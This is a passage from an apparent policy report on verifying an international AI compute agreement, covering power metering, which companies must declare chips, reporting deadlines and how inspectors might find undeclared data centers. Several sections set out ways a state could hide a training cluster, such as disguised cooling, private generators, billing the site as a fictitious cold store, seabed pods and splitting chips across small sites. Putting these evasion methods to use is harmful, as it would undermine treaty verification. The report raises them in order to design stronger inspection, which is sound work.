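The data center counts come from a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who warn that their figure for 10 megawatts is probably too low, partly because it lacks Chinese facilities. Even a serious training project can be small by these standards. According to Ansari, BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of 150 kilowatts, which is hard to distinguish from a supermarket's power use.

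Scher and colleagues would give inspectors ten days from the agreement's start to investigate every site with especially high or unusual power use, including smelters and desalination plants, in case someone had turned one into a data center. This seems workable for sites of 10 megawatts and more, because a country has a limited number of them and a visitor can easily tell a smelter from a data center. Scher and colleagues don't rely on electricity monitoring for clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents or fewer.

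### Power that never reaches the utility

An owner can avoid the utility's meter by generating electricity on site, for example with a gas turbine. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this fairly easy at any scale. They also expect it to attract less attention if governments encourage data centers to bring their own power supply, as the Trump administration has proposed.

Generators leave some traces of their own. A gas plant that turns 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity needs about 57,000 cubic metres of gas a day to supply 10 megawatts. Without a pipeline, it would need roughly two tankers of liquefied gas a day. Inspectors could ask for fuel records as well as electricity bills. But a state can also put a data center next to a dam or power station it owns and connect them with a private cable, so that the data center has no fuel deliveries of its own.

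At a declared site, inspectors should meter the cables that enter the server hall, after the point where the grid supply and any generators join. Utility bills would leave out the electricity from the generators.

### A national energy balance

Since energy is conserved, a drafter might hope to close the books for a whole country:

unexplained energy = generation + imports − exports − metered use − grid losses

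A secret 10-megawatt site running for all 8,760 hours of the year would use 87,600 megawatt-hours, or about 0.088 terawatt-hours (TWh). That would add about 0.02% to the electricity used by the world's data centers, which was about 485 TWh in 2025.

Ordinary losses in cables and transformers are far larger. If a country generates 4,000 TWh a year, roughly as much as the United States, and loses 5% of it on the way to customers, it loses 200 TWh, more than 2,000 times the site's consumption. Even if the country's engineers knew the loss rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, which would be very good, the uncertainty would be 4 TWh, enough for about 45 such sites. That uncertainty would also exceed the 0.88 TWh used by a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents.

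Smaller balance areas help, as they do at a reprocessing plant. If a substation sends out 40 megawatts, its customers' meters add up to 28 and the local lines lose 2, someone is using 10 megawatts without a meter. The national balance may also work in a very small country. If the country generates 5 TWh a year, the 10-megawatt site would use 1.8% of the total.

However, the balance detects only unmetered electricity, and a government hiding a data center doesn't need to steal power. It can have the utility meter the site and bill a fictitious cold store. The site's consumption then counts as "metered use", leaving no unexplained energy. The balance also shows no gap if the site has its own generator and the government leaves both out of its records. Inspectors can find a false customer record more easily by visiting the address than by adding up electricity across the national grid.

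### Metering a known site

The meter is much more useful once inspectors know where the chips are and how many there should be, and it works best for checking that they are off. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, owners would have to power down any hardware whose use inspectors could not verify. Suppose that 10,000 H100-equivalents are supposed to be off and the hall draws 50 kilowatts for lights and security. Even if all of that power went to chips running at top speed, they could perform only about 1.3 × 10^23 16-bit FLOP in a month, a total small enough that the chips' exact efficiency hardly matters.

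A meter can also expose a large false statement about how much the chips ran. If the owner says that half of the 10,000 chips were off throughout March, the site should have used about 3.7 GWh. If the meter shows 7.2 GWh, the owner has to explain the extra 3.5 GWh, which is enough for about 5 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilization. This check would not catch an owner who falsely says that all the chips were forecasting the weather, because a training run could have used the same amount of electricity.

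According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a few standard meters may be enough to measure a whole data center's electricity use, but inspectors then have to estimate and subtract the energy used by everything that isn't an AI chip. Measuring each chip avoids most of the error in that estimate but may require changes to the server design, repeated thousands of times. Metering each server hall separately is probably the sensible place to start, since it excludes most of the energy used for cooling and needs no new hardware inside the servers.

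For research reactors, Reid and colleagues recommend that operators send the IAEA a daily "mailbox" declaration of what they did yesterday and plan to do tomorrow, followed by unannounced visits. Operators can't change a declaration after filing it to suit what inspectors find. A data center could similarly declare its planned jobs each day, with the energy it expects each one to use. Committing to these figures before the meter is read would make it harder for the owner to invent work to account for the electricity used.

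### Existing duties to report energy use

The European Union already collects part of this information. A 2024 regulation requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report each year the site's total energy use and the amount used by computing equipment. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the overhead. The reports are due by 15 May, the same date as the Additional Protocol's annual update.

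If a chip and its share of the server draw 900 watts, 500 kilowatts can power about 550 H100-equivalents, which could perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP in a year. That threshold is low enough to include most sites relevant to a treaty, though not the 16-chip clusters that Scher and colleagues would monitor. But the regulation exempts data centers that serve only defence or civil protection, and the public sees only figures combined across sites.

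Under China's Energy Conservation Law, any organisation that uses the equivalent of 10,000 tonnes of standard coal a year counts as a heavy energy user and must report its energy use to the authorities annually. That is about 81 GWh of electricity, or a constant 9.3 megawatts. A run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s uses 69 GWh, so a company could complete one and stay below the reporting threshold. The authorities can also designate organisations that use more than 5,000 tonnes, or about 41 GWh, as heavy users. This lower threshold would cover that run, but not the same run on the most efficient new chips.

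In early 2024, the US Energy Information Administration used an emergency procedure to try to make cryptocurrency miners report their electricity use. A mining company and a trade association sued, and within weeks the agency had abandoned the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. If a survey for ordinary statistics met that much resistance, a treaty that gives foreign inspectors similar data will need clear authority in domestic law.

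A treaty would also need more frequent figures than the European and Chinese rules provide. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents uses about 876 GWh a year, and a forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP would use 8% of that. If the site reported only an annual total, its owner could attribute the difference to a busy month or a hot summer. Hourly readings would at least show when the extra power was used, so inspectors could ask which declared jobs were running at the time.

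## Deciding who must declare

Someone has to submit those power readings. At a nuclear power station, the responsible party is obvious because one operator holds the licence, runs the reactor, keeps the fuel records and answers to the regulator. At an AI data center, different companies may own the land, the building and the chips, and another company often decides what the chips compute. Drafters must specify which of these companies has to file, in wording that still works after the chips change owners.

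### Nuclear sites and data centers

According to the IAEA, inspectors made more than 3,000 verification visits to over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations in 190 states in 2024. The totals for 2025 were similar, with nearly 3,000 visits in 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Nuclear Engineering International reports that inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, so the average location gets a little over two visits and about eleven days of inspection a year. About 275 inspectors are regularly deployed, according to an IAEA bulletin.

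Nuclear sites also change slowly. CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts* (2026) counts more than 415 power reactors in operation and more than 72 under construction. If a reactor takes seven years to build, about ten open each year, adding 2.5% to the total. American reactors start with 40-year licences, which most owners have extended to 60. Many reactors elsewhere belong to state companies such as France's EDF. Private owners need a licence, and in the United States they need the regulator's consent to transfer it to a buyer. The government therefore knows who must declare a reactor before its first fuel arrives.

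Koopmanschap and Barten use Pilz and Heim's 2023 estimates for data centers. The last column below shows how many inspectors each group would need at the IAEA's ratio of inspectors to locations.

| Group | Number | Inspectors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Locations under IAEA safeguards | Over 1,300 | 275 |
| Data centers above 10 megawatts | 335–1,325 | 70–280 |
| Data centers above 0.1 megawatts | 10,000–30,000 | 2,100–6,300 |

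The 2023 figures cover data centers of every kind, and many of the smaller ones have few or no AI chips. The figures are also out of date. By the end of 2024, the biggest cloud and internet companies alone were running more than 1,100 large data centers, though that count doesn't use the 10-megawatt threshold.

An agreement that covers only the large sites would therefore need an inspectorate of about the IAEA's size. One that covers sites as small as 0.1 megawatts might need more inspectors than the IAEA has employees (about 2,500, according to CNN). Inspectors would also be hard to hire. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, compare the $80,000 to $130,000 a year that international inspectors earn with the $500,000 to $3 million that a senior engineer may earn at a leading AI company. At $130,000 each, 6,300 inspectors would cost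 about $820 million a year in salaries alone.

### A few large owners

Counting owners instead of buildings gives a much more encouraging picture. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds figures for two smaller owners, CoreWeave and xAI. CoreWeave is the largest of the "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Combined with the totals that Koopmanschap and Barten use, the estimates for the end of 2025 are:

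| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle | 9.3 million | 46% |
| CoreWeave | 850,000 | 4% |
| xAI | 550,000 | 3% |
| Chinese buyers, as a group | 1.1 million | 5% |
| Everyone else | 3.4 million | 17% |

Seven companies hold 78% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI doesn't rank the owners below xAI, but CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is bigger than the next 15 American and European neoclouds combined. The eighth, ninth and tenth largest owners can't add much, so the top ten probably hold between 80% and 85%. A drafter could cover that share by requiring declarations from only those ten companies.

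The 3.4 million H100-equivalents in the last row are still enough for about 425 simultaneous year-long runs of 10^26 FLOP. According to Epoch AI, the smaller owners include dozens of neoclouds and the carmaker Tesla, which disclosed 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2025. Some neoclouds take part in "sovereign AI" projects, which governments promote but companies usually own. If the average owner in this group had 1,000 H100-equivalents, the group would have 3,400 owners. The table leaves out smuggled chips, whose holders are the least likely to file a declaration.

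Many chips have an owner but aren't yet in a data center. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were operating. This is a rough guess, based on a delay of one quarter between delivery and use. If it is right, a fifth of the chips sold were on trucks, at server assemblers or in unfinished data halls. Nvidia had another $21 billion of inventory that it hadn't sold or delivered. An agreement that requires only data centers to declare would miss all of these chips, so the duty should apply to whoever has them, starting at the packaging plant.

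The company that owns an AI chip is often not the one that uses it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes longer chains, in which Microsoft rents chips from neoclouds and then rents them to its own customers. The neocloud, Microsoft and the customer could each have a reason to declare such a chip, or each could assume that another had declared it.

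### One campus in Abilene

Stargate is a data center programme that OpenAI runs with Oracle and other partners, and its first campus is in Abilene, Texas. Lancium, a Texas energy company, developed the land. Crusoe, a data center developer, built the data centers through a joint venture with two investment firms, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure. JPMorgan lent the venture most of the money it borrowed. Oracle leases the buildings for 15 years, installs its own chips and rents the computing power to OpenAI.

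Epoch AI estimates that the campus had about 250,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025 and 510,000 in March 2026. At 40% utilization, 510,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in less than six days.

No single company in Abilene could fill in a whole declaration from its own records:

| Fact | Who knows it first-hand | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Address and floor plan | Crusoe | Lancium, Oracle |
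| Electricity used in each hall | Crusoe or Oracle | The power supplier, for the site's total |
| Serial numbers of the chips | Oracle | Nvidia and the server makers |
| Chip-hours for each customer | Oracle | OpenAI, from its bills |
| Purpose of each job | OpenAI | Nobody, unless inspectors monitor the chips |
| Claims on the buildings or chips | The lenders and borrowers | Public filings, in part |

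Oracle could honestly declare every chip it operates for OpenAI without knowing whether OpenAI was training a forbidden model. OpenAI would know what it was training, but probably not the chips' serial numbers. If both companies declared the chips, the national total would count half a million H100-equivalents twice, and if each left the declaration to the other, it would omit them. The agreement should therefore name one company to declare each fact and use other companies' records to check it.

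Abilene is also an easy case because the main companies are American and answer to one government. But Oracle also has a large Chinese customer, TikTok's parent company ByteDance, and Epoch AI's figures for China leave out any computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. When a foreign company rents chips, the state where the chips are located should declare them and name the customer's parent company and country. Otherwise the training run would go undeclared even though the chips were declared.

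### Who can be held liable

Under a treaty, the state answers to the other parties, but it needs someone at home to hold responsible. The European Union's nuclear law goes further and lets the European Commission deal with companies directly. The Euratom Treaty requires whoever runs a nuclear installation to declare the installation's basic technical characteristics to the Commission. If a company breaks the safeguards rules, the Commission can take away its nuclear material or put the company under outside management for up to four months. *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974* (2025) has separate articles for the first declaration and for later changes.

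A similar rule for AI has to apply to a company that knows the facts it declares and would lose something by declaring them falsely. Legal ownership is a poor way to identify that company. Epoch AI notes that outside investors own part of xAI's Colossus 2 data center, and that Meta's Hyperion campus will have joint owners too. Owners often hold such assets through a company set up only for that purpose, which may have no staff. Fining that company for declaring a false serial number would punish investors who have never seen the chips.

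The company that physically controls the chips should be liable for the chip list, whoever owns them. At Abilene, Oracle would answer for the chips and the chip-hours, OpenAI for the description of its jobs, and Crusoe for the buildings and their power supply. The land owner and the lenders would not have to file anything in a normal year, but they would have to report any seizure or sale. Oracle shouldn't be liable for a customer's lie that it had no means of detecting, though it should be if it never asked.

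### How chemical companies declare

Thousands of private companies already submit declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997 and covers chemicals with both peaceful and military uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient of some inks and a precursor of mustard gas. Each government requires its companies to report, with legal penalties for those that don't, and passes the reports to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

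The Chemical Weapons Convention sets lower declaration thresholds for more dangerous chemicals. Schedule 1 covers chemical weapons and their closest precursors, and its limits are very strict. For most Schedule 2 chemicals, a plant must declare if it makes, processes or uses more than a tonne a year. For Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry makes in bulk, the threshold is 30 tonnes of production a year. Plants that make ordinary organic chemicals generally must declare above 200 tonnes a year.

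Governments have declared about 5,000 industrial sites under these rules. In 2019 the OPCW inspected 241 of them:

| Type of site | Inspections in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 42 |
| Schedule 3 | 19 |
| Other organic chemicals | 169 |

That is about 5% of the declared sites, so inspectors would visit an average site once every twenty years. Places under IAEA safeguards get more than two visits a year. The convention also limits inspections of the last two groups to 20 a year in any one country. If an AI agreement copied that limit for its smaller sites, the United States would get at most 20 visits a year, however many such sites it had.

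Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend the OPCW as the institutional model for an AI inspectorate, especially for the way it involves industry. They acknowledge that the model might not carry over, because chemical inspectors can look for a substance such as sarin, which has no civilian use. The OPCW precedent shows that thousands of companies will file declarations, but it is much weaker evidence that inspectors could tell from an occasional visit whether an AI company's declaration was truthful.

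Different limits for different sites would still help keep the number of inspections manageable. Suppose inspectors visited data centers above 10 megawatts as often as the IAEA visits nuclear sites, and visited 5% of those between 0.1 and 10 megawatts each year. Based on the 2023 estimates, they would make between 1,250 and 4,500 visits a year, in the same range as the IAEA's 3,000. But a small site would have only a 14% chance of being visited in three years. If the computation needed for a dangerous model falls threefold a year, these small sites will be important to inspect by then.

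### Sales, loans and short leases

A chemical plant usually keeps the same owner and makes much the same products for years. AI hardware changes owners faster, sometimes without being moved. xAI merged with the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired the combined company early in 2026, so xAI's chips in Memphis had a new ultimate owner twice in a year. In November 2025 the video platform Rumble agreed to buy Northern Data, a German company with about 22,000 Nvidia chips.

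Deals can also fall through. In July 2025, CoreWeave agreed to buy Core Scientific, which owned several of the data centers CoreWeave used, but Core Scientific's shareholders voted the sale down in October. A declaration filed that summer should have named Core Scientific as the owner, even if the sale looked certain.

Lenders can become owners as well. In July 2025 CoreWeave arranged a $2.6 billion loan, secured on chips and other equipment, to serve a contract with OpenAI. If a borrower defaults on a loan like this, the lender may end up with tens of thousands of chips and no experience of looking after them. When an insolvent cloud customer closes, its providers still have their billing records, but the staff who could explain what the computing jobs were for have left. Builder.ai, a London software company, started insolvency proceedings in May 2025, reportedly owing Amazon $85 million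 and Microsoft $30 million for cloud services.

Leases are short by nuclear standards. Meta's initial lease at Hyperion, which it announced in October 2025, runs for four years. Cloud customers can rent for much less time. At $2 an hour, the price Epoch AI assumes for an H100, a customer could rent 10,000 of them for 69 hours and complete a run of 10^24 FLOP for about $1.4 million.

Demand shifts quickly to newer AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that H100s and other chips of the same generation made up 95% of the AI chips Nvidia sold in 2024. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the newer B300 already brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and that the H100's share had fallen below 10%. When their first owners upgrade, old chips often go to smaller companies, which are harder to track.

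### An annual update is too slow

Just before each 15 May deadline for the Additional Protocol's yearly update, the newest figures on file are sixteen and a half months old. *Epoch AI's* estimate of how fast AI compute grows, which *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) summarises, makes it possible to work out how much such a file would miss. If the world's stock doubles every seven months, the declared share at that point is

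2^(−16.5/7) ≈ 20%.

The same calculation for other timetables gives:

| Reporting rule | Greatest age of the figures | Share of current compute on file |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly, by 15 May | 16.5 months | 20% |
| Quarterly, within 60 days | 5 months | 61% |
| Monthly, within 30 days | 2 months | 82% |
| Each delivery, within 7 days | 7 days | 98% |

Even if the stock grew more slowly, at 2.5-fold a year, the share on file would still fall to 28% under yearly updates. The number of reactors grows by perhaps 2.5% a year, so the share of reactors on file would never drop below about 97%.

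CoreWeave, for example, ended 2024 with 250,000 chips, nearly all H100s or the similar H200s. Under yearly declarations, that number would have remained the latest one declared until May 2026. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave was running about 781,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The roughly 530,000 missing from the declaration could perform 67 runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year. Tenants' use of computing capacity also grows quickly. OpenAI's rose from 0.2 to 0.6 gigawatts during 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

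Companies should therefore report events as they happen. The deadlines below are only suggestions:

| Event | Who reports it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Chips arrive at a site or leave it | The company that controls them | Within 7 days |
| A new company takes ownership or control | Both the old company and the new one | Before the change takes effect |
| A customer rents over 1,000 H100-equivalents | The cloud company | 5 days before work starts |
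| A lender seizes chips, or their holder becomes insolvent | The lender or the administrator | Within 2 days |

Chemical regulation has precedents for updating declarations when plans or ownership change. If a company plans extra work with a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemical after its yearly forecast, the state must declare the work at least five days before it begins. American rules give the buyer or seller of a declared chemical plant up to 30 days after the sale to report it. That would be too long for a data center, because a new owner could finish a large training run in that time.

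The extra paperwork looks manageable. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave installed about 247,000 chips in 2025. If they had all come in servers of 72, the company would have had to report about 3,400 servers, or nine a day, and it presumably enters each one in its own asset records anyway. A small neocloud might receive a few deliveries a year. The five days' notice would be more of a burden, because customers often rent chips so that they can start at once. The cloud company could let regular customers file a monthly forecast and report only what exceeds it.

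Unlike a yearly form, reporting by event leaves it unclear whether a company that sends nothing had no changes or forgot to file. Companies should therefore send the equivalent of a null declaration for any month without changes, and a full list of their chips once a year.

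## Searching for undeclared facilities

A monthly null declaration helps only if inspectors already know that a company has chips. If a state leaves a data center out of its declaration, inspectors have to find the site themselves. Nuclear inspectors have searched for undeclared facilities since the 1990s, and one of their best tools is a cotton cloth used to wipe samples from surfaces.

### Uranium dust

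To take an environmental sample, an inspector wipes a surface with a cloth 10 cm square, which picks up millions of dust particles. According to the IAEA's *Detecting nuclear material smaller than a pin*, analysts can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of nuclear material this way. They can also tell whether it is highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, and how old it is. A significant quantity of plutonium, 8 kg, is 8 × 10^15 times a trillionth of a gram, so inspectors can detect a secret plant even if only a tiny fraction of its material escapes. The evidence also lasts, because uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years.

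The method began in Iraq, where bombing had left inspectors unable to take conventional samples at one nuclear site, so they wiped the wreckage with cotton towels. According to the IAEA, they found uranium ranging from depleted to highly enriched. Some of Iraq's uranium contained so little uranium-235 that only electromagnetic separation could have produced it. This technique sorts isotopes with magnets, and no country was known to still use it. The IAEA says further inspections and analyses led Iraq to disclose an undeclared enrichment programme. Other samples showed that Iraq had secretly irradiated uranium to make very small quantities of plutonium.

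Swipe sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces to collect particles, has limits. The IAEA (2022) asked Iran about four undeclared locations and found man-made uranium particles at three of them. It didn't sample the fourth because extensive cleaning and levelling had left nothing worth checking. FDD (2019), a Washington policy institute critical of the 2015 Iran deal, points out that a sample shows only what was on the spot the inspector wiped. But it notes that inspectors found uranium particles at Iran's Parchin military site in 2015, after Iran had cleaned it.

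Inspectors still need to know which buildings to swipe for samples. The IAEA routinely uses satellite images to check what states report and to plan inspections, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). Trade data can also provide leads. If one state reports exporting enrichment equipment to a country that has declared no enrichment plant, inspectors have a reason to ask where the equipment went. Under the Additional Protocol, they can then request access to an undeclared place and take samples there.

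### What a chip leaves behind

AI chips leave no isotopic traces comparable to uranium dust, so a cloth wiped across a server picks up only ordinary dust. A border guard can screen a lorry for plutonium with a radiation detector, but a crate of H100s emits no radiation and looks much like any other crate of electronics on an X-ray.

AI chips leave no residue of past use in the building that housed them. A standard server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg, so a cluster of 1,000 chips weighs roughly 16 tonnes, which a single large lorry can carry. Inspectors who arrive after it has left may find heavy power cables and cooling pipes. They could infer that the room once held many computers, but not whether those computers trained a forbidden model or did other work, such as rendering animation.

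The search therefore has to find a data center while it is standing, ideally while it is running.

### Cooling equipment as the main sign

The equipment that removes a data center's heat usually stands outdoors. Epoch AI recognises AI data centers in satellite images by their cooling equipment, backup generators and substations. Many factories have substations and many hospitals have generators, so Koopmanschap and Barten concentrate on cooling. They ask how recognisable a site remains as it gets smaller:

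| H100-equivalents | Heat | Typical cooling | If nobody hides the site | If the owner hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Cooling towers or water-cooled chillers on a very large scale | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but possible |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly detectable | May escape detection |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hard to distinguish | Harder still |
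| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No distinctive sign | No distinctive sign |

The 10,000-chip site stands out because its cooling is unusually large for the size of its building. The site needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, but cooling towers are mostly found on much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller buildings.

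If a country has a million smaller commercial buildings and 3% of them have a cooling tower, analysts would find about 30,000 buildings with towers. They therefore also have to recognise the type of tower. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a 10-megawatt site needs tall arrays on the ground, while some other buildings have small rooftop units. These ground arrays make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, which gives the detection limit a physical basis.

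A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would normally use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes that sit on the roof or beside the building. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use the same kind. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-metre shipping container with two to six cooling units, and 43% of American commercial buildings have similar packaged air conditioning.

Drones and aircraft can take sharper pictures, and from the side, but these also show only the outside of the building. Flying them requires access to the country's airspace, which a government with something to hide can refuse.

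### Clymer's classifier

The evidence that satellites can find sites above 10 megawatts comes from Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that recognises data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every sampled data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts).

Four sites are a tiny sample. A program that finds half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about one time in sixteen. None of the four was between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the results don't show where in that range detection begins to fail.

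Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single open-source analysis. The analysis shows that sites of that size can be detected, but it doesn't establish the smallest size that could be. A better search might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods.

False alarms also matter, because a program that examined a million buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them would leave inspectors with 10,000 to investigate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says satellites probably can't distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, or always distinguish them from other industrial buildings. It suggests using infrared images to look for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day because their chips run constantly. A cold-storage warehouse or a bakery with night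 shifts could look similar.

Public searches also benefit from what owners disclose. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes a note from Epoch AI's map estimating that 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips were running at one site. The estimate drew on gas turbines that looked connected and on Elon Musk's tweets, which searchers would not have if the owner wanted to hide the site.

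### Hiding a site on purpose

An owner who expects satellite surveillance can pay for less efficient cooling that is harder to spot. Ten sets of air-cooled chillers spread across the roof of a large warehouse could replace the conspicuous cooling towers of a 10-megawatt site. The site could also discharge its heat into water. Ten megawatts would warm a river carrying 50 cubic metres a second by only about 0.05°C. Private generators keep the site out of the electricity utility's records.

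Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the operators actively conceal them. They consider the larger size difficult to hide, but admit that researchers have barely studied concealment. Their only upper limit comes from the chip supply, since a secret cluster can't contain more chips than the total left untraced, which they estimate at about a million.

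A declared data center may be the easiest place to hide undeclared chips. It already has the cooling, power supply and staff, and 1,000 of them would add only 1% to the heat from a 100-megawatt campus. Baker recommends searching rooms that supposedly contain no chips and comparing the building with its plans, as nuclear inspectors do, to find secret rooms. Satellite images can also show undeclared extensions.

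Building a site underground hides it from satellites, but the digging produces piles of earth and lorry traffic. Once the site is running, seismic sensors may pick up the vibration of its fans and compressors. Koopmanschap and Barten stress that these sensors have to be nearby, so inspectors can use them to confirm a suspicion but not to search a country. Damping the vibrations could also prevent detection.

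The sea might look like a better hiding place because it provides free cooling. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, work through the case of 100,000 H100-equivalents in 75 to 100 steel pods on the seabed. They allow up to 200 megawatts for the chips, servers and network. To keep the warming of the surface below 0.3°C, which is within natural variation, they calculate that the current would have to flow at

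2 × 10^8 watts / (4 × 10^6 × 0.3 × 100 × 10) ≈ 0.17 metres a second.

The 4 × 10^6 is the number of joules needed to warm a cubic metre of seawater by one degree, and the last two numbers are the width and depth, in metres, of the water that carries the heat away. Coastal currents usually flow faster than this, so a thermal satellite would probably detect no warming. In a calm lake, the surface could warm by 0.7 to 2.4°C.

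Underwater microphones work slightly better. The pods' transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and a sensor might hear them from 5 to 20 km away. The sensor would normally have to be inside the state's territorial waters, which extend 22 km from the coast. Wind farms and ships' generators hum at the same frequencies, so inspectors would still need to look at the seabed, for instance with a sonar drone.

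Repairs are a bigger problem for the owner. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour. Not every fault needs a technician on site, but many network faults do, and the pods are sealed, so the owner would have to install many spare chips and connections or keep sending ships.

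Teague and colleagues conclude that satellites would be most likely to expose an underwater site while its owner was building or repairing it. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables that such a site needs. They think, probably correctly, that a cheat would find it easier to use a mine or an ordinary industrial building, where deliveries and staff attract little attention.

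### People and purchases

People and purchase records can reveal a site that looks like an ordinary warehouse. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include satellites, and five include whistleblower protection. Some also include interviews or tracking where AI researchers work. If dozens of leading engineers leave their jobs and stop publishing, that is reason to ask what they are doing.

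These methods depend less on a building's size than satellites do, but not entirely. Suppose that each person who knows about a site has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99^n,

or 63% for 100 people and 10% for ten. If fear of punishment cuts the individual chance to 0.1%, even 100 people give only a 10% chance. Protection and rewards for informants therefore matter a great deal, and a treaty can do little about fear in a police state except offer informants safety abroad.

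Small sites also need fewer people. At Meta's rate, a cluster of 1,000 chips would be interrupted about every two days and a cluster of 100 about every three weeks, so one technician might look after several small sites.

Purchase records can reveal even small quantities of chips. The diverted shipments that C4ADS traced were worth about $268,000 each on average, or around ten chips at $25,000 to $30,000 a chip. That is a thousandth of what satellites can reliably find. Buyers sometimes publish the evidence. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of procurement documents that the Chinese military published over three years, and reports that the military is acquiring advanced American chips.

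A government could stop publishing such documents once it knew that inspectors were reading them, but it has less control over foreign suppliers' records. Baker would also monitor purchases of the other equipment that data centers need, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* makes a similar suggestion about data centers' suppliers. A buyer who obtained chips through smugglers may still have ordered chillers, transformers and network switches under a real company's name. A site with only 100 chips, though, needs little extra equipment beyond a few air conditioners.

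### Visiting a suspected site

Inspectors who receive a tip about an undeclared AI facility need the right to act on it. The Additional Protocol requires inspectors at undeclared places to take environmental samples first, but wiping surfaces would not help them find AI chips. An AI agreement should instead let inspectors look inside at once, open the racks and test any chips they find.

Inspectors also have to arrive quickly, because the Protocol's usual 24 hours' notice is long enough to load 16 tonnes of servers onto a lorry. They could ask for a satellite or a local observer to watch the exits from the moment they give notice, and treat any lorry's departure as grounds to search it. The treaty could also ban deliberate concealment. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* cites START, the US-Soviet treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, as a model for commitments not to interfere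 with the other side's satellites.

### When a site too small to find matters

If satellites can't reliably find sites with fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents, a secret project could already complete a year-long run of 10^26 FLOP in a building that they would probably miss. If the dangerous run is larger, the owner has to wait for better algorithms and data to shrink it. The next table shows how long that would take:

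| FLOP needed today | Chips for a year-long run today | Falling twofold a year | Threefold | Sixfold | Sixtyfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 7,900 | Already fits | Already fits | Already fits | Already fits |
| 10^27 | 79,000 | 3.0 years | 1.9 years | 1.2 years | 6 months |
| 10^28 | 790,000 | 6.3 years | 4.0 years | 2.4 years | 1.1 years |

The table assumes that 10,000 H100-equivalents is the right detection limit, that the chips run at 40% of full speed, and that nobody notices them for a year. It also assumes that a secret project doesn't need many extra chips for experiments and benefits from progress elsewhere as fast as everyone else, which may overestimate the project. Other assumptions underestimate what it could train. The detection limit really depends on heat, and at the B200's efficiency, 10 megawatts could support about 16,000 H100-equivalents. If concealment raises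 the limit to 100,000, the 10^27 run also fits within it today.

Satellites can't help enforce Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 FLOP, because about 80 H100-equivalents in a single shipping container could perform that much computation in a year.

A larger project could also spread its chips over many small sites, each just below the registration limit. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reports that the original definition in Scher and colleagues' agreement made this too easy because the limit applied only to computing power. MIRI has since added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the total memory of 16 H100s. In its simulations, the added limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites.

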